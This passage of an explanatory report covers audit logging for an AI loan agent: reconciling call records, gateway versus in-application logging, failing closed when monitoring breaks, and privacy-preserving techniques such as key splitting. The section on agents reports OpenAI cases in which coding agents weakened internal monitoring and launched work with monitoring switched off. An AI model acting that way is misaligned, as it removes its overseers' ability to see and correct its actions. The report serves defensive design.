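The true number may be higher, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The firm therefore matches the two lists by response identifier and gets 985 pairs. That leaves 15 calls that only the host has and two that only the firm has. The two turn out to be requests that timed out before they reached the host. The 15 need more work:

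- Nine were automatic retries, which the product had logged as part of the original call.
- Four fell on the next day in the firm's time zone.
- Two came from the loan agent's account at three in the morning, and nobody can explain them.

The purpose of the exercise is to find cases like the last two, which could be an engineer's test, use of a stolen key, or real loan decisions that the product failed to log. The firm should ask the host for any records it still has of them before they are routinely deleted.

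Reconciliation doesn't require anyone to share prompts, so it can work even under zero data retention, as long as the host keeps a list of calls for billing. But many usage reports give only totals, so a bank that wants this check should make sure the software firm's contract with the host calls for a list with identifiers.

Matching totals would still not prove that the log was complete, because the host can't count calls to a different model provider or tool calls that the product carried out itself. The credit bureau's invoice could serve as the second record for credit queries, and the bank's access log could do the same for salary checks.

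Snowflake, a data-platform company, reports that when it first compared its internal telemetry with its AI providers' bills, it couldn't attribute nearly 50% of the spending. The same work uncovered a billing error, for which it got a refund. Snowflake uses the example to sell a monitoring product and doesn't say how it calculated the figure, but the case is a warning that a company's own log can miss a great deal, and the refund shows that a provider's count can also be wrong.

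### Logging in the application or at a gateway

Gaps like the 13 missing calls would be less likely if a gateway kept the log instead of the application. A gateway is a server that sits between a company's programs and the models they call. It can record every request that passes through it, including those from forgotten scripts written without logging.

| | Inside the application | At a gateway |
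|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sees internal steps, such as a loan officer's override, but only where developers added logging | Sees all traffic that crosses it, but not what happens inside the application |
| Cost | Work on every application, repeated as it changes | One system to run, which can delay or stop all traffic if it fails |
| Privacy | Content can stay with the team that needs it | Prompts from every team may end up in one place |
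| Who controls the switch | The application's developers | Whoever runs the gateway |

The loan agent needs both, because neither alone would show that the model recommended a refusal and that the officer accepted it without opening the file.

Snowflake says that with its gateway, no client can opt out, but this holds only if programs have no other way to reach the model. In Snowflake's examples, a developer points a program at the gateway by changing an address in its settings, and could presumably change it back. A company using the gateway therefore has to block direct connections to model providers and keep the providers' access keys in the gateway. The Vanguard USA reports that federal agencies also recommend a monitored gateway for the network access that AI agents need.

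The gateway's operator can also turn logging off. Snowflake's product has separate switches for telemetry and content, so a cautious administrator may record token counts but not prompts. That is reasonable for a meeting-notes assistant, but for the loan agent it would cause the same problem as OpenTelemetry's defaults.

When records cross company boundaries, the companies have to negotiate who runs the gateway. If the software firm runs it, the bank still has to ask for the log. The bank could insist that the agent's model calls go through its own gateway, which would give it every prompt directly. But it would also see the agent's standing instructions, which the software firm may regard as its main trade secret. Both might accept a neutral operator, or a gateway that encrypts the instructions separately, though either would cost more.

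Measured costs are scarce. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for automated screening added 23% to computing costs, and that Anthropic reduced the increase to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. Judging content as it passes is more demanding than storing it, so a bank can't use these figures to work out what a complete log would cost.

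Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where companies cut costs by logging perhaps one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for spotting trends but not for reviewing individual decisions, since a log of one loan decision in 1,000 would almost certainly omit the one an applicant complains about.

### Stopping work when monitoring stops

A gateway or log store will break down at some point, and the company has to decide whether the agent should then stop or keep running. Most software keeps running, because its owners would rather lose some log entries than lose business, but an agent that "fails closed" stops.

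For the loan agent, the product would send each record to the log store and wait for confirmation before taking the next step. If no confirmation came, it would hold the application and tell the loan officer to assess it by hand. This is acceptable in lending because an applicant loses little by waiting an hour. A hospital's emergency system might do more harm by stopping than by running unrecorded for a while. A compromise is to save records on the local machine during an outage and stop only when the storage fills up or a time limit passes.

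A confirmation from the log store proves only that it received something. The store might still discard the entry, or an alert might go to an address that nobody reads. Dummy events sent regularly, like the test key that could have exposed OpenAI's missing audit records, would catch both faults if someone checked that they reached a person.

Agents that write and run software pose another problem because they may be able to change the monitoring. OpenAI reported two cases from October 2026 in which its agents weakened internal monitoring during coding work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

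OpenAI's first remedy is to block such changes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has updated Auto-Review, which it now requires for all internal use of its coding product, Codex. Auto-Review was already supposed to stop attempts to bypass security measures, and it now has specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring and to check that monitoring is applied correctly.

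The second remedy is closer to failing closed, but it was only planned when OpenAI published the cases. Each category of work would need a safety case for its monitoring, a documented argument, with evidence, that the monitoring is adequate. OpenAI's systems would automatically end any work that did not meet this requirement. This would address a gap OpenAI had found in several other cases, where a monitored agent launched new work with monitoring turned off.

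The planned rule looks more dependable than the updated reviewer. A reviewer has to recognise a harmful change among thousands of ordinary ones, and an agent may describe the change as routine. A system that starts work only after confirming that a monitor is attached doesn't need to judge an agent's reasons. However, agents must not be able to edit the rule, because they could then exempt themselves. OpenAI also said it had no satisfying explanation yet for the agents' behaviour, which is another reason to prefer a control that doesn't depend on one.

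A cloud host could enforce a similar rule for its customers by refusing any request from the loan agent's account without a trace identifier. This would catch careless omissions, but it wouldn't stop a firm from attaching an identifier and then deleting its own log.

### Monitoring without reading everything

All these designs create more copies of the applicant's data, or at least more places it could leak from. Several techniques reduce that risk, and some deliberately prevent the host or developer from seeing content.

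**Redaction** removes sensitive details before storage. Software can reliably delete an account number, which has a fixed format, but may miss a divorce that the applicant mentioned in passing. Redaction can also delete evidence of discrimination. If the model refused the loan because it treated her surname as a sign of her nationality, a log without surnames would hide that. Storing the removed details separately, as with the key to the case numbers, would preserve that evidence.

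Replacing text with a hash, as the audit-trail library does, has a similar limit. Anyone with the hash can check whether a prompt produced later is the original, but they can't recover a lost prompt from it. Short, predictable texts are also easy to guess. If the output can only be "approve" or "refuse", anyone with the hash can hash both words and see which one matches, unless the firm added a secret random value to the text before hashing it.

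**Aggregate summaries** give counts or patterns and leave out individual conversations. Rao and colleagues describe Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises how people use its models, and quote its creators on the "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". They also repeat the creators' warning that such a tool can't definitively determine what a user intended. The bank could spot a pattern in a monthly table of refusals by region, but the table wouldn't explain any individual refusal. A region with only one applicant would reveal that person's result, so each region shown needs a minimum number of applicants.

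**Splitting the key** lets a company store an encrypted log that no single party can read. Suppose the secret key is 7, and the software firm draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 4 at each step. It gives the first point (11) to the bank, keeps the second (15) and gives the third (19) to an independent auditor, then deletes the key and the line. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and trace it back to 7. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because lines from every possible starting value pass through it. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps a single point from revealing even partial information about the key.

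With this arrangement, the cloud host could store the software firm's log but not read it. If the firm refused to cooperate after a complaint, the bank and the auditor could open the log together. But the host could still delete the encrypted file, and if two of the three lost their shares, nobody could read it. The scheme also protects only the stored copy, since the host's machines must normally decrypt a prompt for the model to process it.

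**Confidential computing** aims to keep the host from reading the data it processes. The processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't inspect, and signs a statement identifying the program. The software firm's system checks this statement before sending the prompt. The protected program could run the model, screen the request for abuse and write a log that only the bank's key can open. The host would receive only a count and a warning category. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever checked the program, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

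With this design, as with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer holds the only readable record, which is a problem if the customer is the suspect. Splitting the key could solve this if the companies agree to it in advance. The bank could hold one share, an independent body another, and a court or regulator a third in reserve. The host would read nothing in ordinary use, and a customer under investigation couldn't keep the log closed by withholding its share. The companies would still have to agree on who may ask to open the log and what evidence they would need.
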